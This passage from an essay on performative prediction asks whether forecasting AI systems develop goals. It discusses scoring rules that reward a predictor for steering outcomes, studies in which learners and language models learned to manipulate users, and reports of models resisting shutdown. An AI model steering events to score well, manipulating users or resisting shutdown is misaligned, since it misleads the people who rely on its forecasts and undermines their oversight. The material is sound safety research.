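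A predictor inside the world has a harder task than Laplace's intelligence, which looked at the universe from outside and told nobody what it saw. For example, an engineer could easily wire a box with a red light and a green light to receive a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turn on the other one. Anyone who knows the wiring can predict the box perfectly if they keep the prediction from it, but any prediction the box receives will be wrong.

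Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything in it, but an observer who is part of the universe might not be able to.

The argument goes back to the 1960s, when the philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who wants to do the opposite of whatever someone predicts. Even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, the person could use the same data and laws to work it out and then act against it. Scriven thought this made some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, no matter how much the predictor knew or how fast it could calculate.

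In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson objected that Scriven had taken for granted that, when the prediction is kept secret, the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will calculate, which includes the predictor's own calculation, and the person faces the same problem in predicting the predictor. Each may have enough time to finish against some opponents, but there may be no pair of time limits under which both finish against each other. This objection does not help a predictor that publishes its answer, since the person then only has to read it.

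David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, gave the limit a more general form in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His simplest result resembles asking a machine, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer would be wrong. Wolpert proved that every device that is part of the universe it predicts has some question it can't answer correctly, whatever the laws of physics and however powerful the device. He also showed that at most one of two such devices can predict the other without error, as long as people can choose each device's question independently.

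These arguments concern predictors that must always be right about a definite outcome. A predictor that can publish a probability is less constrained. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast, one that stays correct after people react to it, exists whenever their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. For a single probability, this can be proved with a graph. If f(p) is the probability of the event once p is published, the graph of f(p) for p from 0 to 1 starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p, because f(0) can't be negative, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't exceed 1. A curve without jumps must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the published probability is correct at any point where it does.

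No published forecast can be accurate for the box with two lights if the box lights green when the published chance of red is 50% or more, and red otherwise. A crowd usually reacts more smoothly, because some people act on a 10% risk and others wait for 60%, so an accurate public forecast can still exist even when people react to it. But there may be several accurate forecasts, and the report that looks most accurate may not be one of them.

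### A failing bank and a sold-out concert

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.20 if the published risk is below 0.5, and with probability 0.99 otherwise, because a high figure starts a run. Two reports, 0.20 and 0.99, are self-consistent, meaning that each matches the risk that results from publishing it.

Now grade the forecaster by squared error. If she publishes p and the true probability is then q, her expected error is

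(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how far her report is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome remains. When a report is correct, the first part is zero. The second part is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for the first report and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second report. A system that minimises expected error will therefore publish 0.99, and the bank will probably fail.

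The system can do this without disliking banks. If panic left the bank with an 80% risk and calm left it with a 1% risk, the same system would publish the reassuring figure, because it favours whichever future is easier to predict. It is still goal-directed, since it selects its output for the effect that output will have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which corresponds to reducing the first part of this formula, from steering, which corresponds to reducing the second. Someone who sees only the final error can't tell whether a system has learned or steered.

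A preference about the bank can change this system's best report, although the farmer's preference about rain did not change hers. Suppose the designers take 0.2 off the penalty whenever the bank survives. The expected penalty becomes 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0 for publishing 0.20, and 0.0099 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0079 for publishing 0.99. The system now publishes 0.20 and the bank probably survives, but only because the designers gave the system a preference for that outcome.

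Another proper scoring rule would not make the system neutral either. A neutral rule would have to give every correct report the same expected score. But under a strictly proper rule, a graph of those scores against the probability always curves, so some correct reports score better than others. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring self-consistent report on a yes-or-no question is always either the highest or the lowest available.

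In the bank example, the report that scores best is true, but in other cases it can be false. Suppose a website publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out, and fans who see a high figure hurry to buy tickets, so that the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a report of 0.5 matches the probability it produces. But the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and smallest at 0 and 1.

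| Published probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only honest report has the highest expected error. The website gets the lowest expected error by announcing that the concert is certain to sell out, or certain not to, and both announcements are false. The logarithmic penalty rules out these extremes, because it is infinite when something happens that a forecaster called impossible. But the best report is still too extreme. It is about 4% when the true probability is about 13%, or about 96% when the true probability is about 87%.

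Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the only self-consistent report is not the best-scoring one. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report for a randomly chosen smooth reaction f is almost never exactly self-consistent, unless it is extreme, such as 0 or 1.

Even a forecaster with little influence can score best with a noticeably inaccurate report. Suppose that raising the published probability by 10 points moves the true one by only 1 point, and that the self-consistent report is 94.4%. Expected squared error is then lowest for a report of 100%, which makes the true probability 95%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the truth, about the same as moving 7 points of probability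 from one outcome to another. The simulated reactions were linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to what would happen in practice.

For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close as they like to a correct one, provided they know a limit on how strongly people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, such a rule might make an expert lose millions of dollars for a mistake when the true probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents for the same mistake when it is near one half.

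### When does training reward influence?

This doesn't show that a trained predictor would publish 0.99. Any system that exploits its influence can achieve a low expected error, but a system learns to do this only if the strategy arises during training and is rewarded.

Training on a fixed record of the past does not reward a model for using its predictions to influence outcomes. Suppose developers train a model on the files of 10,000 old concerts, each marked as sold out or not. Changing a prediction can move it closer to the recorded result or further from it, but cannot change the result. The best the model can do is match the frequencies in the record. If a website later publishes the model's forecasts for new concerts, they may be wrong because readers' reactions can affect sales, and the old records don't include such reactions. Even so, training has not taught the model to exploit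 its readers.

Selecting models on their results after release, by contrast, can favor predictions that influence the outcome. Suppose the website runs twenty versions of its model in twenty cities and keeps whichever has the lowest error. A version that always reports 50% has an expected error of 0.25, while one that always reports 100% has an expected error of 0.10. The website keeps the second version, even if the engineers only want accuracy and have never thought about fans' reactions.

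However, training a model on data collected after release does not necessarily reward it for influencing outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues study developers who publish a model, collect the results, train a new model treating those results as fixed, and repeat. If the website first publishes a 90% chance of selling out, concerts sell out 82% of the time. It then publishes 82%, and they sell out 75.6% of the time. Each round reduces the distance from 50% by a fifth, so after ten rounds the published chance is about 54%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well-behaved and people do not react too strongly. They call the model it converges to "performatively stable" and use "performatively optimal" for the model with the lowest error after people have reacted to it.

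Retraining thus takes the website to the honest report, which also has the worst error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case and treats it as a reason to look beyond stable models, but it is an advantage for someone who wants honest forecasts. The bank example shows a disadvantage. Retraining that starts below 0.5 settles on 0.20, while retraining that starts above 0.5 settles on 0.99, and the bank probably fails. The procedure prefers neither outcome, but it does nothing to avoid the worse one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extended the result to a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data. These methods only have to do nearly as well, on average, as the best single model would have done on the same outcomes.

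In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how a change in the training method could bring out the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. They gave a learner two random numbers to predict, both averaging zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. The learner could therefore make the first forecast worse now to make the second easier later.

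Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave the false forecast. The loss function was the same in both cases, but the added selection compared learners after their earlier forecasts had taken effect.

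In another test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain one point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set it to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have refused the trade. But in three of five runs using Q-learning, a standard method, it kept making the trade 80 to 90% of the time, even with no selection between learners. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each choice. A learner that mostly repeats the same choice usually receives the delayed point from its previous trade while making the next one, so the trade appears to raise its immediate reward. A learner designed to ignore future rewards may therefore still act as if it were pursuing them.

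Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted what its users would click. By design, users grew more interested in the topics they saw and used the service less if they disliked them, so some change was expected. Adding population-based training made the predictions more accurate and made the readership and its interests change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. To prevent it, they moved learners between copies of the environment so that each one's influence benefited whichever learner came next. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in most versions of the two small tests but did not work for the news service.

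These were very small systems. Researchers later found a related effect in language models, though in assistants rather than forecasters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence, even when only 2% of users were.

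*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways the incentive could arise, including economic competition. If customers choose among forecasting companies by their published error, a company that announces that a sell-out is certain will beat an honest one, and the market will select for steering, as population-based training does. Hudson also warns that a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it can influence events. So training on a fixed record removes the reward for steering but doesn't guarantee that the finished model won't steer.

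### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed grading a system only on answers that people never see. They assumed the worst about the system, namely that it was extremely intelligent and would manipulate its users if that earned it more reward. Their design, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. The operators ask a question, such as what a company's profit will be, and the oracle computes an answer.
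2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real result, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down before they read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and then the answer can't affect the result through its readers. So its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody saw the report. If the bank's risk is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle will answer 20%, and this will still be correct after publication.

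At the concert, the answer would not stay correct. If 30% of such concerts sell out when there is no forecast, the oracle answers 30%, and publishing this raises the true probability to 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw its prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When investors did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. (A self-consistent prediction did exist. It was 10.5, which the network had no reason to give.)

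A prediction of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast may be exactly what the user wants for a warning. If the system predicts that a flood would kill 300 people if nobody were warned, a mayor can order an evacuation, and the forecast is useful even if nobody dies. But a road authority may need to know how busy a motorway will be after drivers have seen the traffic forecast, and this kind of prediction leaves out their response.

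The design is also slow and inflexible. If 1% of questions end in an erasure, it takes 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 grades. The operators have to leave some answers unread even when they badly need them. They can't ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The grading system has to find out the result by itself and resist manipulation. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors will try the treatment after an erasure.

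*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. Its operators never have to discard an answer, but they have to trust that the model correctly represents a world in which nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers thought to be safe. That could stop it from persuading people to release it, but a published probability that a bank will fail can be enough to start a run on that bank.

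### A separate forecast for each action

Another approach is to predict what would happen under each action the user might take. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right, because the forecast determines the care. If the system reports 70% or less, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. If it reports more than 70%, the patient gets extra care and the risk is 20%. Retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The report with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, and at that level the patient gets no extra care.

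If the system makes a forecast for each action, it can report a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it, and the doctors can choose the care. But the hospital can grade only the forecast for the action it takes. If both forecasts are accurate, the patient gets the care and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the system falsely reports a 95% risk with the care, the doctors withhold it, and the accurate 90% forecast has an expected squared error of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast improves the system's score, and the hospital doesn't discover the error because no patient gets the care.

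The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single predictor honest if the user always takes the action that looks best. Hudson discusses two ways around this result. The user can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but would then sometimes have to take a terrible one. Or the user can let the predictor choose the action and reward the predictor according to how good the result is, but this gives it the user's goals, so it is no longer neutral.

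In earlier work, Hudson and Johannes Treutlein proposed a third way, in which two predictors compete. Both forecast the result of every action the user could take. After the user acts, each gets its own score for that action minus the other's score. If both are honest, their scores are equal and each gets zero whichever action the user takes, even if its result is hard to predict. Neither therefore gains by steering the user towards actions whose results are easy to predict.

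When two forecasts for an action differ, the user must also believe the more favourable one. Suppose that both predictors at the hospital falsely report a 95% risk with extra care. Either can gain by switching to the true figure of 20%, because the doctors will believe it and give the care. The accurate predictor's expected squared error is then 0.16, while the other's is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225, a difference of about 0.56. A predictor that made a bad action look good would lose in the same way, because the doctors would take that action and the forecast would be scored against the outcome.

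Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that under these rules, whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the user takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it. It also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form achieve this, so competition between predictors is not enough on its own to ensure honesty. A large number of possible actions need not be a serious obstacle, because the user can divide them into two groups, ask what would happen after choosing from each, discard one group and repeat. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

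The experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* used a simulated user with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson deliberately let training reward each model for its effect on the user's choice. Models trained alone became the most accurate about the action the user chose, because they pushed the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the user did better. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It did so faster and to a greater extent than removing the reward for influence, but only when the competing forecasts differed slightly. The differences were statistically significant, though the environment was tiny and artificial.

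The proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities. If one has much better information than its rival about a particular treatment, it can win by steering doctors towards that treatment, so it again has an incentive to do so. Using two copies of one network, as Hudson did, keeps their information similar, but the copies may also share the same mistakes, which competition between them can't expose. Forecasts for actions that the user rejects also need not be accurate. The user can get honest forecasts for some of these actions by occasionally taking one at random, and she can limit the random choice to actions she would tolerate.

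The method suits a hospital better than a bank, because doctors decide on the treatment, whereas thousands of customers decide separately whether to withdraw their money. A regulator could still ask in private what would happen if it published a 20% risk of failure, published a 99% risk or guaranteed everyone's deposits. In the first two cases, the risk would match the published figure, so either forecast would be correct. The regulator would have to choose between them based on whether it wants the bank to survive.

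## Does becoming a very good predictor require goals?

The proofs about honest forecasting assume that the forecaster already has its evidence. Solomonoff's ideal predictor takes whatever data arrive and has unlimited time to work on them. A real forecaster has limited time, so it has to decide which reports to read, which calculations to finish and when to stop. Deciding well means choosing actions for their consequences, which is what makes a system goal-directed.

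### Choosing what to find out

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will beat pure predictors even at prediction, because a system that is good at choosing actions can use the same skill to choose what to learn from.

Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, every threshold in that range is equally likely, and each test gives a clear answer. A laboratory that tests ten randomly chosen doses will, on average, narrow the threshold down to a range about 17 milligrams wide. A laboratory that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it with each test, and after ten tests the range is about 0.1 milligrams wide. Random testing would need roughly 2,000 tests to do as well on average.

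Branwen finds choices like this at every stage of a system's work. A neural network can concentrate on the most relevant part of its input, or spend longer on a harder question. During training, it can pick the examples it would learn most from. It can also design experiments. An adaptive clinical trial, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need.

Branwen adds what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. Branwen says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. Even then, the proof shows only that some agent is at least as good as the best tool, not that anyone's training method will find that agent.

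Branwen also makes a separate economic argument. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, a faster computer can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed while they stay involved. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, were deciding more and more games.

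This gives companies a reason to build agents even if agents predict no better than tools. Whether good prediction needs goals depends only on the first argument.

### Plans that meet obstacles

The laboratory is aiming for a narrow range, which is a very modest target. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the group that Karnofsky criticised), gives a reason to expect more from systems that take on harder work. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things, in the behaviourist sense, are more or less the same fact.

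Soares starts from how often plans go wrong. To finish a long project in the real world, a system has to notice each obstacle, get round it and return to the same target. If it changed targets at every obstacle, it would rarely reach the original one. Wanting, in this sense, means only returning to one target through many kinds of obstacle. Soares concludes that an AI that succeeded at long tasks without more wanting of this kind would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise".

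He also claims, with what he admits is less argument, that the system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. An AI might similarly come to pursue a mix of things that accompanied success during training. If it had also become very good at getting round obstacles, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

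Soares writes mainly about carrying out projects, but predicting can be a long task too. To judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a system may have to look for a proof, abandon dead ends and keep coming back to the question. Soares's argument applies to these obstacles as well, even though they all arise within the calculation.

Critics who replied to the post denied that the link is so strong. A system that can tell you which action would produce the most X may not want X, since it may answer equally well about Y. Its users then choose the target by choosing the question, whereas the usual arguments about dangerous AI assume that people cannot control what the system wants. The critics accused Soares of switching between these two meanings of "want", and I think they were right. A language model can suggest a way round each obstacle when asked without holding on to a target that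 nobody asked it to pursue.

A defender of Soares can answer that nobody can complete a long project by asking the system one question at the start, just as no chess program can list its moves before the game, because they depend on what the opponent does. The system has to give new advice after every surprise, and the resulting loop of questions and answers then pursues the target as persistently as any agent. The critics could accept that the loop has a goal but reply that the model inside it may only ever be answering "what should happen next?", and that a different user could use the same model for the opposite project.

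Tests of AI models give Soares some support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used simple exercises to measure traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair problems. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so the two scores could rise together for many reasons. More directly, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which some leading models resisted shutdown while a task was incomplete. Developers had already trained those models to complete tasks, so the experiments don't show what a pure predictor would do.

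One critic gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI would write novels that won at least half of their blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. No well-known contest of this kind between whole novels took place by the deadline, so the first forecast is hard to score. The second forecast is even harder to score, because the critic had no definition of "tool-like" that Soares's side would accept. Another participant replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about finding such a definition.

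The same critic expected most real-world agency to come from the scaffold around a model rather than the model itself. This was only partly right, because scaffolds did turn language models into agents, but developers also began to train models on whole runs of the loop. The coding agents of 2026 partly fit both sides' views. They return to their target after a failed test, as Soares expected, but they usually take up a new target when the user makes a new request.

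### An aim that stops at the question

The laboratory that keeps testing the middle of the range has no preference about where the threshold lies. A manufacturer who hopes the chemical is harmless and a campaigner who hopes for a ban would do best to test the same doses. The aim of finding the threshold is local because it ranks only how much the system knows about the question, whereas a preference about the world ranks the possible answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the organisation's predictor "a single overarching aim", to model the world accurately, which is local in this sense.

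A local aim can still become broader, depending on what the system can do. Suppose a system gives a bridge a 50% chance of opening by June and can take one action before its final forecast.

| Action | Probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.25 |
| Read a travel blog | 55% or 45% | 0.2475 |
| Read the contractor's progress report | 90% or 10% | 0.09 |
| Get the building permit cancelled | 1% | 0.0099 |

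For a system predicting whether a bridge will be built, the progress report is the best thing to read, whether or not anyone wants the bridge. But cancelling the permit would reduce its prediction error further, because that would settle whether the bridge gets built. A system that always took the action that left it least uncertain would therefore try to stop the bridge, even though nobody had given it a preference about bridges.

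Designers can prevent this by allowing the system only to read. They can also redefine a successful search as one that brings the forecast closer to what the evidence supports, so that the system would get no credit for cancelling a permit. Choosing which calculation to run next is safer than choosing an experiment, because finishing a calculation can't delay a bridge's construction. Branwen worries that a sufficiently clever planner might discover dangerous intermediate goals while working out how to plan, and act on them. But that would require some way to act, as well as more than a local aim.

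In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They say the predictor need not do these things itself, because a scaffold that people can inspect can do the searching and pass it the results. In the bridge example, the code could query the predictor about how its answer would change after each possible result of each search, calculate the expected errors and fetch the progress report. The predictor would answer "what if" questions, and the rule for choosing among searches would be in the code for anyone to read.

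Bengio and colleagues would allow tool use only to reduce error on the current question, and the results could reach the predictor only as further information. If developers train a component to choose searches, they should reward it for bringing the predictor closer to its training target, not for effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a system to later work, so nobody has measured how well it would compete. Asking the predictor about every possible result of every search would be slow, and a model trained to pick a good search directly could avoid most of that work.

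A predictor can also leave a question open. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories, A and B, that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them. LawZero's system would average the two and have no drive to find out more.

Averaging the predictions of competing theories correctly reflects the predictor's uncertainty, but it can be much less accurate than predicting after an experiment has shown which theory is right. Suppose two equally likely theories give a new drug a 90% and a 20% chance of working. The predictor reports 55%, and its expected squared error is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If an experiment first showed which theory was right, the expected error would be the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.125, about half as large. A predictor could therefore make the best possible use of the evidence it is given and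 still be less accurate than a mediocre one with better evidence.

Someone has to want to run the experiment, but that can be the user. She could ask the predictor which experiment would best separate the two theories, just as she could ask about any other action, and then decide whether to run it, given the cost and the risk to patients. How much a system loses by having no curiosity of its own depends on how often such decisions come up and how quickly people can make them.

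### How automated forecasters learn to search

Experiments on automated forecasting give some idea of how much searching is worth. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, separate two ways in which a forecast can fall short. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a forecaster has not read an important article about a bill before parliament. Depending on what the article contains, everything published so far supports either a 90% or a 30% chance that the bill will pass, and the two are equally likely. From what the forecaster has read, the right probability is 60%, but it reports 70%. Its expected squared distance from the best available forecast is

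½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.10.

Of this, 0.09 comes from not having read the article, which Ye and colleagues call the information gap. The other 0.01 is the reporting gap, which comes from saying 70% when the available evidence supports 60%. A predictor can close the reporting gap with no action other than reporting, but closing the information gap requires someone or something to find the article.

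Early projects trained models only to report forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions with known answers and another 100,000 synthetic ones, using headlines collected in advance. The model matched OpenAI's o1 on accuracy, to within statistical error, and had half its calibration error, the gap between how confident a forecaster is and how often it is right. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this kind of training doesn't change how a model gathers information.

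These projects used reinforcement learning because good examples for a model to copy are scarce. Forecasting is hard for people too, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that detailed, correct records of the reasoning behind a forecast are difficult to obtain. Outcomes are much easier to collect, so developers let the model reason in its own way and reward it when its forecast is accurate.

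Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions. Afifi and colleagues report that training raised its score by 7 points with research notes and by 3 points without them, so more than half of the gain depended on having the notes. A separate research phase had produced the notes before training began, which means the forecaster benefited from evidence that it had not learned to look for. LawZero proposes a similar division of labour. Its weakness, as Jeen and colleagues acknowledge, is that training cannot recover a fact that the notes left out.

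In 2026, researchers also began to train models to search for information. Afifi and colleagues gave a model 2,113 questions whose answers were already known from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model could take up to ten steps to search the web, read pages and look up financial data before it submitted a probability p. Filters removed anything published after the date of the forecast. The model's reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the event had happened and 0 if it hadn't.

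The trained model had a squared error of 0.254 on 265 new questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, which had the same tools. Afifi and colleagues present this as beating frontier models. However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so none of the systems did better than that, at least on this measure and on questions chosen because the betting had not settled them. The market's prices, the only human benchmark in the study, scored 0.189. On the 104 most uncertain questions, the prices scored 0.232 and the trained model 0.274.

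The most useful evidence the models received was the market price, which other people had already worked out. With the price, the models' errors fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the crowd. Without it, the commercial models' errors were 0.055 to 0.075 higher, a difference several times larger than any improvement from training.

Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model learned to submit an answer almost every time, up from 79%. Calibration error also fell in a version without searching, from 0.170 to 0.103, so a system can learn to report its uncertainty more accurately without learning to search.

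Training also reduced the model's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, mostly because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing useful. The rules allowed only three searches per question, so there was little to gain from persistence, even though one might expect a reward for accuracy to make a model seek more information or show the stubbornness that Soares describes.

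Afifi and colleagues reproduce an example of this habit, in which the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter blocked a page about the 2018 nuclear withdrawal, so the model tried another search, which led to an article about the 2024 election. The filter blocked that too. The model's reasoning still considered what Trump might do if he won. It eventually gave a 20% chance of a meeting, and it scored well because no meeting took place. It had worked around two blocks in search of evidence but found little, and its good score came mostly from a cautious guess.

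Ye and colleagues found a clearer benefit from learning to search. They had a model forecast the same event on several dates, using only articles available by each date, and scored every forecast against the final outcome by squared error, summed over all the possible answers. On one set of questions, the model's error fell from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after it, where spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. On a second set, its error fell from 0.612 to 0.528. They also gave the evidence found by one version of the model to another version to read, and found that training had improved both the searching and the reporting.

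Ye and colleagues also found that training can introduce a preference of sorts. Both teams used a method in which the model tries the same question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version divides each score's difference from the average by how much the scores vary within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that, with large groups and fixed evidence, this division can move the probability that training favours away from the true one. If an event has a 30% chance, and the scores vary half as much when it happens as when it doesn't, the favoured odds double, and the model learns to overstate the chance, as the tumour classifier did. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the division.

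These experiments suggest that accuracy improves when a system learns which searches are useful, but they do not show that a good predictor must have preferences about the world. Learning to search in this way goes beyond what LawZero would allow its predictor. Bengio and colleagues warn that training a predictor on feedback from its own interactions brings back the pressure towards goals that their design is meant to remove. They would have to put the learned searching in a separate component, and no one has yet tested whether doing so reduces accuracy.

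The forecasters trained on Polymarket questions learned from events that were already over, so they could not earn a reward by changing the answer. *FutureWorld* trains agents on a live stream of questions whose outcomes are still open. An agent that can only read can do little to affect those outcomes, but one that could also post messages or place bets might learn that bringing about an outcome is sometimes easier than predicting it.

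## Can goals appear in a system trained only to predict?

Suppose someone gives a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, the first pages of the diary of Victor, a clerk who is scheming to inherit his aunt's house. He has talked her into changing her will, and her solicitor is coming on Friday. The last line reads "Before then I must". A model trained on thousands of crime novels and court reports will give high probabilities to continuations in which Victor hides a letter from the aunt's son or coaches her on what to tell the solicitor.

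To predict Victor's diary well, the model has to represent what he wants and how he thinks he can get it. Representing this doesn't make the model want the house, just as working out the plan wouldn't make a detective want it. Victor chooses the step he thinks most likely to succeed, while the model estimates how likely the diary is to describe each step next. If three in ten such diarists lose their nerve at this point, the best prediction is a 30% chance that Victor will too. If he has been clumsy so far, the prediction should allow for more blunders. The same model can also continue the son's diary, where the likely next steps keep Victor out of the house.

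### Characters with goals

A prediction like this becomes behaviour when a program samples from it and adds each result to the diary. Once the diary says that Victor has hidden the letter, the model predicts what a man who has done that would write next. If the program then inserts an obstacle, such as a phone call from the son, the next entries will probably describe Victor dealing with the call and going back to the will. Because the text keeps returning to one target despite obstacles, it shows a goal in the behaviourist sense for as long as the diary lasts. If a scaffold sends the emails that Victor writes, they could cause a real aunt to lose her house.

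In 2022 a writer known as Janus proposed calling the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises this view, in which a base model is an engine that can generate many characters to suit the text it receives, rather than a single agent. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described the behaviour of chatbots as role play and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model may not have settled on one. If the user reruns its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers.

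*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Training moves the probability the model assigns to each continuation towards how often human authors continued similar passages that way. With unlimited representative data and perfect training, the model would become a mixture of those authors, weighted by how likely each is to have written the text so far. If Victor's opening pages could have been written by a real schemer or by a novelist making fun of one, the prediction covers both possibilities until a later line shows which is right.

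The mixture can include authors more dangerous than Victor. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider how people might get useful work from a powerful predictor by giving it the start of a document that would contain that work. They warn that asking for more means starting from a less likely document, which increases the risk.

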